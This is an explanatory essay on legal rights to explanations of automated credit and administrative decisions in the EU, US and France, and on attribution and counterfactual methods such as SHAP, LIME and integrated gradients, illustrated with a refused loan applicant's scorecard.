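Other courts have recently asked for more detail. PPC Land mentions a court in Wiesbaden that ordered SCHUFA to disclose the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%. It also reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny energy services to a consumer. A better explanation wouldn't have helped the agency, because Article 22 did not permit it to automate the decision.

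### Decisions in which a human takes part

If full automation is as rare elsewhere as it seems to be in British finance, a right that depends on it misses many decisions.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses this gap. Its right to an explanation, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right can therefore cover decisions in which a human made the final choice. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the affected person's own view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

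The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than on the company that built it. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer reviewed Ana's score, she could learn from an explanation of the system's role whether the officer treated 180 points as final or as one consideration among several. The term "main elements" is vaguer. It could mean the few factors that mattered most, or it could include the officer's reasons for refusing, which would bring the explanation closer to a justification.

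It is harder to say when the right begins to matter. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended timetable, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, only the first three sections of Chapter III move to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, though many summaries say simply that the high-risk rules have moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't among the exceptions, so it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also notes that the general date has not changed.

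The right may nonetheless have little effect until the end of 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed part. A rejected job applicant could argue that a system is covered as soon as it appears in Annex III. The employer could answer that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The wording supports either reading. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 to make systems understandable to deployers and open to human oversight are also postponed, so if the applicant is right, an employer may have to explain a decision before its supplier has to help it do so.

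Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and for consumer loans another law now does. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness check that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision wasn't based solely on that processing. The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

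This is probably the most useful European rule for Ana. She wouldn't have to prove that no human had considered her application, and the explanation comes with a review in which she could point out a wrong date or an illness behind her late payments. The creditor still has to explain its assessment, but it doesn't have to defend its lending policy. Since this is a directive, she would rely on the national law that implements it, and the details may vary between countries.

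In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which full automation is allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision, which would settle an old dispute in favour of companies that automate. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments, which are already law. PPC Land's report on the June 2026 ruling still described the data protection package as a proposal, and said that European privacy authorities objected to its narrower definition of personal data.

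### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, lenders must give reasons when they refuse someone credit, whether or not the decision was automated. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, has required this since 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B and publishes an official interpretation of it.

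Under the CFPB's interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must decide and notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can choose the reasons by any of several methods, which may produce different lists.

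The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".

A lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" to mean that the applicant hasn't lived at the address long enough. Someone who reads "age of automobile" therefore can't tell whether the car was too old or too new, or why its age mattered to the lender.

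A lawful notice to Ana might consist of "payment record", "length of credit history" and "debt relative to income". She would not learn that she had 180 points and needed 200, or which payment the lender thought was late. If the lender had used a credit score from a bureau, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would entitle her to that score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them). The lender would still have to give its own reasons, because a factor that lowered the bureau's score may not have led to the refusal.

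The American rules are more precise than the European ones about decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If Ana had passed with 205 points and a loan officer had then refused her after reading her file, the lender would have to name the factors the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard had also counted them. If her score had fallen into a grey zone that required a human assessment, the lender would have to give reasons from both stages. If a rule had rejected her automatically because of a specific fact, such as an earlier bankruptcy, the lender would have to disclose that fact. These disclosures wouldn't explain why an officer didn't make an exception for her, but the rules do stop a lender from attributing an employee's decision to a score.

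### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B was written for scorecards and loan officers, but the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal is the same for every technology. A lender may not use a model that is too complex for it to give those reasons, and not understanding the model is no defence.

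The circular explains why Congress required lenders to give reasons. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants can learn how to improve their credit or correct a mistake in the information the lender used. A bare list of factors serves these aims unevenly. Ana can use "payment record" to work out where to look for an error, but "age of automobile" is poor advice to someone who doesn't know whether a newer or older car would help.

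The CFPB warns in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender therefore can't prove that it has named the real reasons just by using a popular explanation method.

A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking the closest reason from the government's sample form. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. The lender would probably break the law by writing "insufficient projected income", even if it believed the profession mattered because of what people in it earn.

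The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three general reasons: the CFPB wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies; it was cutting back enforcement and had less need of guidance; and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. The CFPB also claimed that much past guidance went beyond the law, but the notice doesn't identify any such error in the two circulars. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", although the CFPB said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

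The legal duty still applies because it did not come from the circulars. The Act requires a lender to give specific reasons, and the official interpretation requires those reasons to be accurate. An applicant could make the 2022 argument in court today using those texts alone. But the regulator's clear statement that complexity is no excuse is gone, and a lender may now judge that guessing at its reasons carries less risk of enforcement.

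Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that Regulation B stopped referring to disparate impact on 21 July 2026. Under this doctrine, a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory because it harms one group much more than others, and a lender might have to defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The doctrine was one of the few ways American credit law could make a lender justify a factor rather than just name it. The law firm considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

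Colorado will soon require disclosures that Regulation B does not. From 1 January 2027, banks there must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). State rules will extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). Ana would finally see the move-in date the lender has for her. Someone whose data are correct would gain much less, because a complete list of inputs doesn't show which ones mattered.

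### Where the law demands a justification

Public bodies often have to explain more than private companies do. In France, the code on relations between the public and the administration has two separate requirements. Under one of them, a person about whom a public body has made a decision based on an algorithm can ask for the data and their sources, the parameters and their weights in that person's case, the operations the algorithm carried out, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. This is a causal account, and in some respects it is closer to the Austrian expert's list than to what the Court of Justice required.

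The second requirement applies to unfavourable decisions whether or not a computer took part. The body making the decision must state in writing the considerations of law and fact on which it rests. A caseworker who refuses a benefit therefore can't send the claimant only a score and its weights. The letter has to state which facts the agency found and which provisions it applied to them to reach the refusal, and a court can examine each of these.

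In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an administration must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An administration therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. The CFPB reached a similar result for lenders in a 2022 circular, but unlike the French rule, the circular no longer stands.

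The table compares the duties owed to the affected person.

| Law | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the person can obtain | Causes or justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that made the decision or supplied the decisive score | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the system used | Causes |
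| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system; practical reach uncertain until December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Causes, and perhaps some human reasons |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | Credit checks that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review | Causes |
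| Regulation B (US) | The lender | Credit refusals, however made | The specific principal reasons | Causes, without how or why |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The bank | Refusals of loans or accounts in which it used AI | The data used, and a way to correct them | Neither in full: mainly the inputs |
| French administrative code | The public body | Individual decisions based on an algorithm | Data, weights and operations; if unfavourable, also the grounds in law and fact | Both |

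## Finding the decisive factors by comparison and attribution

Ana's American lender must name its principal reasons for refusing her, so it needs a way to choose among four factors. It can't just name the factor on which she has the fewest points, because the factors have different maximums. The Federal Reserve Board approved two methods for choosing in October 1982, in *Regulation B interpretations adopted and three previously proposed amendments withdrawn* (1982). The CFPB, which later took over Regulation B, kept both methods in its official interpretation.

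Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and rank the factors by how far she falls below it. A lender may take the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off, or the average of all applicants. Suppose the averages at Ana's lender are as follows.

| Factor | Ana | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
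| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 80 | 85 | 5 | 105 | 25 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 55 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 22 | −13 | 27 | −8 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 22 | 230 | 50 |

Ana's biggest problem is her short credit history when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, and her payment record when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are correct. Most people near the cut-off have a few late payments, so hers hardly distinguish her from them, but they do distinguish her from the average applicant.

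The reference group is the set of people a method compares someone with, and here the choice of group determines the reason. If the lender gives only two reasons, it can list "length of credit history" and "debt relative to income" using one group, or "payment record" and "length of credit history" using another. Someone who read the first letter would not suspect that payments were an issue. The CFPB's interpretation does not require the lender to tell Ana which group it used.

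The lender could also compare her with an applicant who has the maximum on everything. Payment record and credit history then tie for first place. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. The approved methods give such different results for Ana that it is hard to say what this standard rules out.

Comparing Ana with the group that just passed seems better for finding out what separated her from a loan, while comparing her with all applicants seems better for finding out what is unusual about her file. Neither ranking shows which single improvement would have been enough, which is a counterfactual question. Ana needs 20 more points, and raising her credit history to the average of all applicants would bring her score to only 198, which is still too low to pass.

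### Dividing a score when the factors interact

These gaps are easy to calculate because the scorecard adds up separate points. Ana's credit history is worth 20 points whatever her debts are. In a more complex model, late payments might lower a heavily indebted applicant's score a lot but barely change the score of someone without debts, so the payment record would have no fixed point value.

Lloyd Shapley worked on an equivalent problem in game theory in 1953. Several players earn something together, each player's contribution depends on who else has already joined, and they want to divide the proceeds. To use Shapley's solution for a credit decision, one treats the factors as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ factors and $S$ some of them. Let $v(S)$ be the average score that the model gives when the factors in $S$ have Ana's values and the reference group supplies the rest. With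 no factors fixed, $v(\emptyset)$ is the reference group's average score, and with all of them fixed, $v(N)$ is Ana's own score. The Shapley value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the average score when factor $i$ is added to the factors in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the factors. So the Shapley value of factor $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orderings.

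This is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole difference between Ana and the reference group.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference to every set of other factors have equal values.
- Null player: a factor that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each factor's value is the sum of its values for those two.

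This uniqueness, which people often cite as a reason to trust the method, holds only after someone has chosen $v$, and therefore the reference group. The axioms don't determine whether to compare Ana with those who just passed or with everyone.

On an additive scorecard, the formula gives back the gaps from 1982. Let $a_i$ be Ana's points on factor $i$ and $m_i$ the reference group's average. Then

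$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_j + \sum_{j \notin S} m_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = a_i - m_i.$$

The difference is the same for every $S$, and the weights add up to 1, so $\phi_i = a_i - m_i$. Compared with those who just passed, Ana's values are −5 for payment record, −10 for debt, −20 for credit history and +13 for residence. They add up to −22, which is 180 minus 202. American lenders had therefore been calculating Shapley values, with the signs reversed, for decades before companies sold them software to do it.

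### How SHAP estimates the values

The number of sets to average over doubles with every factor. Four factors give 16 sets, and thirty give more than a billion. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a set of tools that estimate the values from a sample. One of its methods would work like this for Ana:

1. Pick a person from the reference group and put the factors in a random order.
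2. Replace that person's values with Ana's one at a time, in that order, and run the model after each replacement.
3. Credit each change in the score to the factor just replaced.
4. Repeat this with other people and other orders, and average the credits for each factor.

Another version picks sets of factors at random, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, with 100 samples from the reference data and 500 sampled sets. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same applicant can rank the factors differently, as happened to the analyst Martens and colleagues described.

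A user of SHAP also has to decide how to handle correlations between factors. Suppose the tool has fixed Ana's short credit history and needs values for the other factors. It can take them from anyone in the reference group, but this ignores the correlations and may produce people who can't exist, such as someone with a three-month credit history and ten years of late payments. A model may behave strangely on such inputs because its training data included none like them. Alternatively, the tool can take the values only from people whose credit history resembles Ana's, which keeps the correlations.

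Keeping the correlations also has a drawback, because a factor that the scorecard ignores can receive a value. Imagine that the lender's records also contain age, which the scorecard doesn't use, and that everyone of Ana's age has 20 points for credit history. Apart from this link, neither age nor credit history is related to any other factor. Compared with all applicants, credit history has a value of −18 and age has a value of 0 if the tool breaks the correlation. If the tool keeps it, fixing Ana's age already lowers the expected score by 18, because her age reveals her credit history points. Whichever of the two comes first in the order gets the full −18, so each averages −9 across the orders.

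A lender that put "age" in its letter on this basis would be naming a factor it never scored, which Regulation B doesn't allow. Bilodeau and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown that the version that keeps correlations can give large values to irrelevant factors. Breaking the correlations is the safer choice for finding the reasons to put in a refusal letter, but the −9 could be a useful warning to an auditor that credit history partly stands in for age.

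### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model's behaviour only for inputs similar to one person's data. It makes many slightly altered copies of Ana's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her original file, and reports the formula's slopes as the explanation.

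On the scorecard, this measures something different from the gaps. If the program varies Ana's points directly, every slope is about 1, because one more point on any factor raises the total by one. If it varies the raw data instead, the result depends heavily on how far it varies them. Suppose the lender gives 35 points for any residence of six to nine years, and Ana has lived at her address for seven and a half. If the copies change that by only a few months, they all get 35 points and LIME shows no effect from residence, but if they change it by several years, LIME does show an effect.

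Integrated gradients, from Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, uses a reference again, usually a single artificial case called the baseline. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the person in small steps. At each step it measures the model's slope for every factor, meaning how fast the score would change if only that factor changed. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies each average by the distance that the factor travelled. For a person $x$, a baseline $b$ and a model $f$, factor $j$ gets

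$$(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

This requires a model with slopes, such as a neural network, so it doesn't suit decision trees, whose scores move in jumps. If the inputs are Ana's points, all the slopes are 1, and using the averages of those who just passed as the baseline again gives −5, −10, −20 and +13. But engineers often set the baseline to zero. Ana's contributions would then be 80, 45, 20 and 35, and the largest, +80, would come from her payment record. This correctly describes how she got to 180, but it is a strange answer to someone who asks why she was refused.

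### The same attribution for two different rules

The methods above agree on an additive scorecard if they use the same reference, but things can go wrong when factors interact. Suppose one lender refuses people who have both a thin file (little credit history) and high debt (the AND rule), while another refuses people who have either (the OR rule). An applicant has both, and each lender compares the applicant with someone who has neither. The results are as follows, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

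| Values taken from the applicant | AND rule | OR rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Thin file only | 0 | 1 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. For the thin file,

$$\phi_{\text{AND}} = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12, \qquad \phi_{\text{OR}} = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12.$$

High debt also gets one half under both rules, so the two applicants receive the same explanation. But only the applicant under the AND rule can get the loan by paying off the debt. The family that Arunkumar described was in the same position as the applicant under the OR rule, because its assets and its home each barred it from public housing.

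These values are exact, so better sampling wouldn't help. The two factors are interchangeable in each rule, so symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1. Any method that satisfies both axioms must therefore assign one half to each factor.

Integrated gradients gives the same answer if one smooths the rules so that they have slopes. Let $x$ measure how thin the file is and $y$ how high the debt is, each from 0 to 1. Then $xy$ is a smooth AND rule and $x + y - xy$ a smooth OR rule, and each factor gets one half under both. LIME does better if it is fitted close to the applicant, where $x$ and $y$ are both 1. The slopes there are 1 and 1 for the AND rule and 0 and 0 for the OR rule, which correctly indicates that changing one factor a little helps only under the AND rule. But a person refused under the OR rule would be told that neither factor had any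 effect, when both were reasons for the refusal.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is very general. Their theorem, published in a journal in 2024, covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate functions of each factor, a factor's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

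The theorem also assumes that some of the reference group differ noticeably from the applicant on the factor in question, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant while following a simple bent line elsewhere. Most neural networks are this flexible.

Someone might use an attribution to judge whether raising a factor would raise or lower the score. One measure of their success is the probability of a right answer for the hardest model in which the score rises, plus the same probability for the hardest model in which it falls. A coin toss gives one half for each, for a total of 1. By the theorem, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

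The proof is easiest to see with two models that use only income. Both give Ana 180 points, but one gives more points to people who earn slightly more than she does, and the other gives them fewer. The designer can then set the scores of people whose incomes are far from hers so that the reference group averages 202 points under both models. By completeness, income's attribution is 180 − 202 = −22 in both. Someone who sees only the −22 cannot tell Ana whether a raise would help her.

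A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that more of a factor would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the factor is unimportant. People do read attributions in these ways. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer drug trials, and who took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on survival results.

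Because a theorem about the hardest cases may have little bearing on the models companies actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on simple curves and trained neural networks. They picked curves at random from a family too simple for the main theorem to apply, and the sign of the attribution was still wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables (one on credit approvals) and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and tested them on 20 examples. They changed one factor at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded the network's actual response, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted it.

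SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On the tabular data, LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better but often failed too. No method worked well on the images. These results make it hard to argue that the theorem describes only unusual cases, but they don't show that SHAP is useless for every purpose, because the networks were small and the tests covered only fairly small changes to single factors.

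Linear models don't have this problem because each factor has a constant slope, so an applicant who knows how her value compares with the average can tell from the attribution whether a higher value helps or hurts. A model that is additive but not linear can still have the problem, since a scorecard might take points off for both very new and very old cars.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to test it. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether any of ten factors matters, meaning that a 5% change in its value moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the factors do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender could easily do this, but Ana has no access to the model, so she depends on the lender to ask the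 right question for her.

The −22 still correctly measures how far income moved Ana from the reference group's average, which is roughly what the regulators of 1982 wanted lenders to report. The theorem is a problem for people who treat the number as advice, or as proof that a factor was harmless.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related result for much simpler functions, where attribution to single factors fails even if only one group of factors is correlated. The paper argues that this failure is more surprising because one expects trouble from complicated models. It proposes giving credit to groups of factors. For the AND rule, that would mean reporting the combination of a thin file and high debt as one reason, which is how most people would describe the rule anyway.

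### The dispute over irrelevant factors

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), who explain models with formal logic, are more hostile critics. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, they argue that Shapley values can mislead even when calculated exactly. They start from the idea of a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of factor values that fixes the decision whatever the other factors are. They call a factor relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant factor, they say, has no importance for the prediction and should get no credit.

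*Explainability is Not a Game*, the version they published in 2024, gives the example of a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for arts students from elsewhere, and none for anyone else. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one activity, but its Shapley value is 0. The values for her other features are about 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for studying science.

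The zero arises because learning that she is an honours student raises the average prediction in some orders and lowers it in others, and over all the orders these changes happen to cancel exactly. If all combinations of values are equally likely, the average prediction is 17/12, or about 1.4. Learning first that she is an honours student lowers it to 1. But if one already knows that she studies science, the average is 0.5, and learning that she is an honours student raises it to 1.

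If the predictions for the two groups of arts students fall, one from seven to three and the other from four to two, honours status becomes the most important factor, even though nothing about honours students has changed. Marques-Silva and Huang find this unacceptable, because predictions for people quite unlike the student determine how important her own characteristics seem.

They also checked every rule that can be built from four yes-or-no factors, except the two that always give the same answer. The most common of the problems they looked for occurred in more than 99% of the rules, and another occurred in only 1.9%. The worst problem, in which every relevant factor gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, never occurred in these rules, although it does occur in the college example. These are percentages of possible rules, so they don't show how often a real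 applicant would receive a misleading explanation.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses several versions of the objection that the college example is artificial. It shows that the same thing can happen in models that predict any real number and in models whose output changes smoothly. In its smallest example, which has only two factors, the one that determines the prediction gets 0 and the other gets 0.25. The choice between breaking and keeping correlations can't be the cause, because the factors in these examples are independent and both choices give the same numbers.

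Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who admit that SHAP has limitations but defend it on the grounds that it has been very effective in practice and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and want the main conclusions of work that relies on SHAP reassessed. The defence is somewhat convincing in science, where a Shapley value may suggest a hypothesis that somebody then tests, but much less so in lending, because nobody runs an experiment to check the reasons in a refusal letter.

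The weak point of the criticism is its first premise, that a factor outside every sufficient reason doesn't matter. On Ana's scorecard, if her payment record, debt and credit history stay as they are, she can reach at most 185 points, even with a perfect 40 for residence. Those three factors form her only sufficient reason for refusal, so residence is irrelevant in the logical sense. Yet its Shapley value is +13 or +8, depending on the reference group, which is misleading by the critics' definition. Most people would probably find it useful, since her long residence did raise her score, though not by enough.

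The college example is harder to defend. Studying science does lower the expected number of activities, so −0.5 is a correct answer to a question about averages. But the researchers who first used Shapley values to explain models took a value of zero to mean that a factor contributed nothing. On that reading, the student's honours status had no influence on a prediction that it completely determined. A lender that left such a factor out of its letter would struggle to convince a court that it had disclosed its principal reasons.

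### Replacing the average with a test of sufficiency

The critics would keep Shapley's formula. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute the problem to using average scores as $v$, and they propose a simpler definition. Under it, $v(S)$ is 1 if Ana's values for the factors in $S$ are enough to guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant factors then always get 0. The honours student's status gets 1, and her other two factors get 0.

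For Ana, $v(S)$ is 1 only if $S$ contains payment record, debt and credit history. Each of these gets one third, and residence gets 0. These attributions no longer depend on a reference group, although they do depend on which combinations of values count as possible. But the three factors are now tied, so a lender that wants to name two principal reasons would have to choose between them.

To calculate the new scores, Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a program called nuSHAP. It adds the factors in random orders, much as SHAP does, and credits the one that makes the set sufficient. They chose a sampling method with a guarantee about the size of the error. Checking whether a set is sufficient would take far too long for a large model, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases. If every sampled case that shares Ana's values on those factors also has her result, the program treats the set as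 sufficient. They acknowledge that its explanations are therefore accurate about the data but may not be accurate about the model.

It would be difficult to do much better. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a factor is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of model, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast. A measure that gave zero to exactly the irrelevant factors would also settle which factors are relevant, so computing it is at least as hard.

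Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, scoring the similarity of the tools' top five factors from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average scores ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. The average was about a third for census data on income, which is the closest of these to Ana's case. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools. Low agreement doesn't show which tool is right, since they measure different things.

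The new scores don't distinguish the AND rule from the OR rule. Under the AND rule, a thin file and high debt guarantee a refusal only together, so each gets half the credit. Under the OR rule, either one guarantees a refusal, so whichever comes first in the order gets all the credit, and each again gets half on average.

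## What would have had to be different

If an attribution assigns half of a refusal to high debt, the applicant still doesn't know whether paying off the debt would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation answers that question by stating what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the version that most later work follows. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted them on £45,000. The three researchers hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it and do better next time, without the lender having to describe its model. The Court of Justice suggested something similar when it said that CK might learn how far different data would have changed her result.

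### Finding the nearest approval

A refused applicant could usually pass in countless ways, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change. Let $x$ be the applicant's actual values, $f$ the model and $y'$ the score that the applicant needs. A program searches for new values $x'$ that solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, which is zero when $x'$ scores exactly $y'$. The distance $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the applicant's actual values, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If $\lambda$ is small, $x'$ stays close to the applicant's values but its score misses the target, so the program raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the score is close enough.

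The answer depends heavily on $d$. Ana needs 20 more points. If $d$ adds up the squares of the changes, many small changes make a shorter distance than one big one, so the nearest approval has 5 more points on every factor. Its distance is 100, compared with 400 for 20 more points on a single factor. If $d$ adds up the changes themselves, every way of adding 20 points is equally near.

Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by a measure of how much people vary:

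$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value on factor $k$ and the median value. Suppose it is 20 points for payment record, 10 for debt, 8 for credit history and 6 for residence. Adding 20 points for payment record now counts as a distance of 1, while the same increase counts as 2 for debt and 2.5 for credit history, so the program recommends changing only the payment record. Minimizing this distance tends to change few factors, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence.

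To see how much this matters, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then used a program to find changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Using squared distances on the raw numbers, the program changed the student's race to white, the exam score to 28.9 and the grade average to an impossible 5.3. With the distance above, it left the grade average alone but still changed the race to white, and raised the exam score to 33.5.

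The second answer changes the student's race, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an answer that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction was independent of it. None of the program's answers for the white students changed their race, although the same network had assessed them.

### Ana's three routes

Three of Ana's factors could each supply the missing 20 points.

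| Factor | Now | Needed if nothing else changes | Maximum | Rank against those who just passed | Rank against all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 80 | 100 | 120 | 3 | 1 |
| Debt relative to income | 45 | 65 | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 55 | 40 | not a deficit | not a deficit |

Residence alone could not have changed the decision, because Ana could gain only 5 more points from it. The other three answers are all true, and the lender could put any of them in a letter. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that different methods, and even a single method, can return different valid counterfactuals for the same case.

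They aren't equally useful to her. If she has savings, she can pay off some debt this month, but it will take time for her late payments to matter less and her credit history to lengthen. Paying off debt is therefore the quickest change she can make, even though debt isn't first in either ranking of the gaps. If the lender named only the top factor, she would learn only about a problem that she has to wait out.

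The lender might also benefit from choosing which factor to mention. If Ana disputes one of the late payments, the lender can avoid the dispute by sending an accurate letter that mentions only her debt.

### From a nearby input to something a person can do

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering factors that he or she can act on. They search for the cheapest change $a$ that leads to approval, written as $+1$:

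$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x) \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x).$$

$A(x)$ is the set of changes open to this person. It excludes changes to immutable factors such as age, and it lets some factors change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. If the program shows that the problem has no solution, this proves that the person has no recourse. An ordinary search that finds no solution doesn't prove this, because it can miss one that exists.

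Even a fully readable linear model can leave people without recourse, depending on the cut-off. Suppose Ana needs the money before her payment record or credit history can improve. Full marks for debt and residence would bring her score to 220, so she could not pass if the cut-off were 230.

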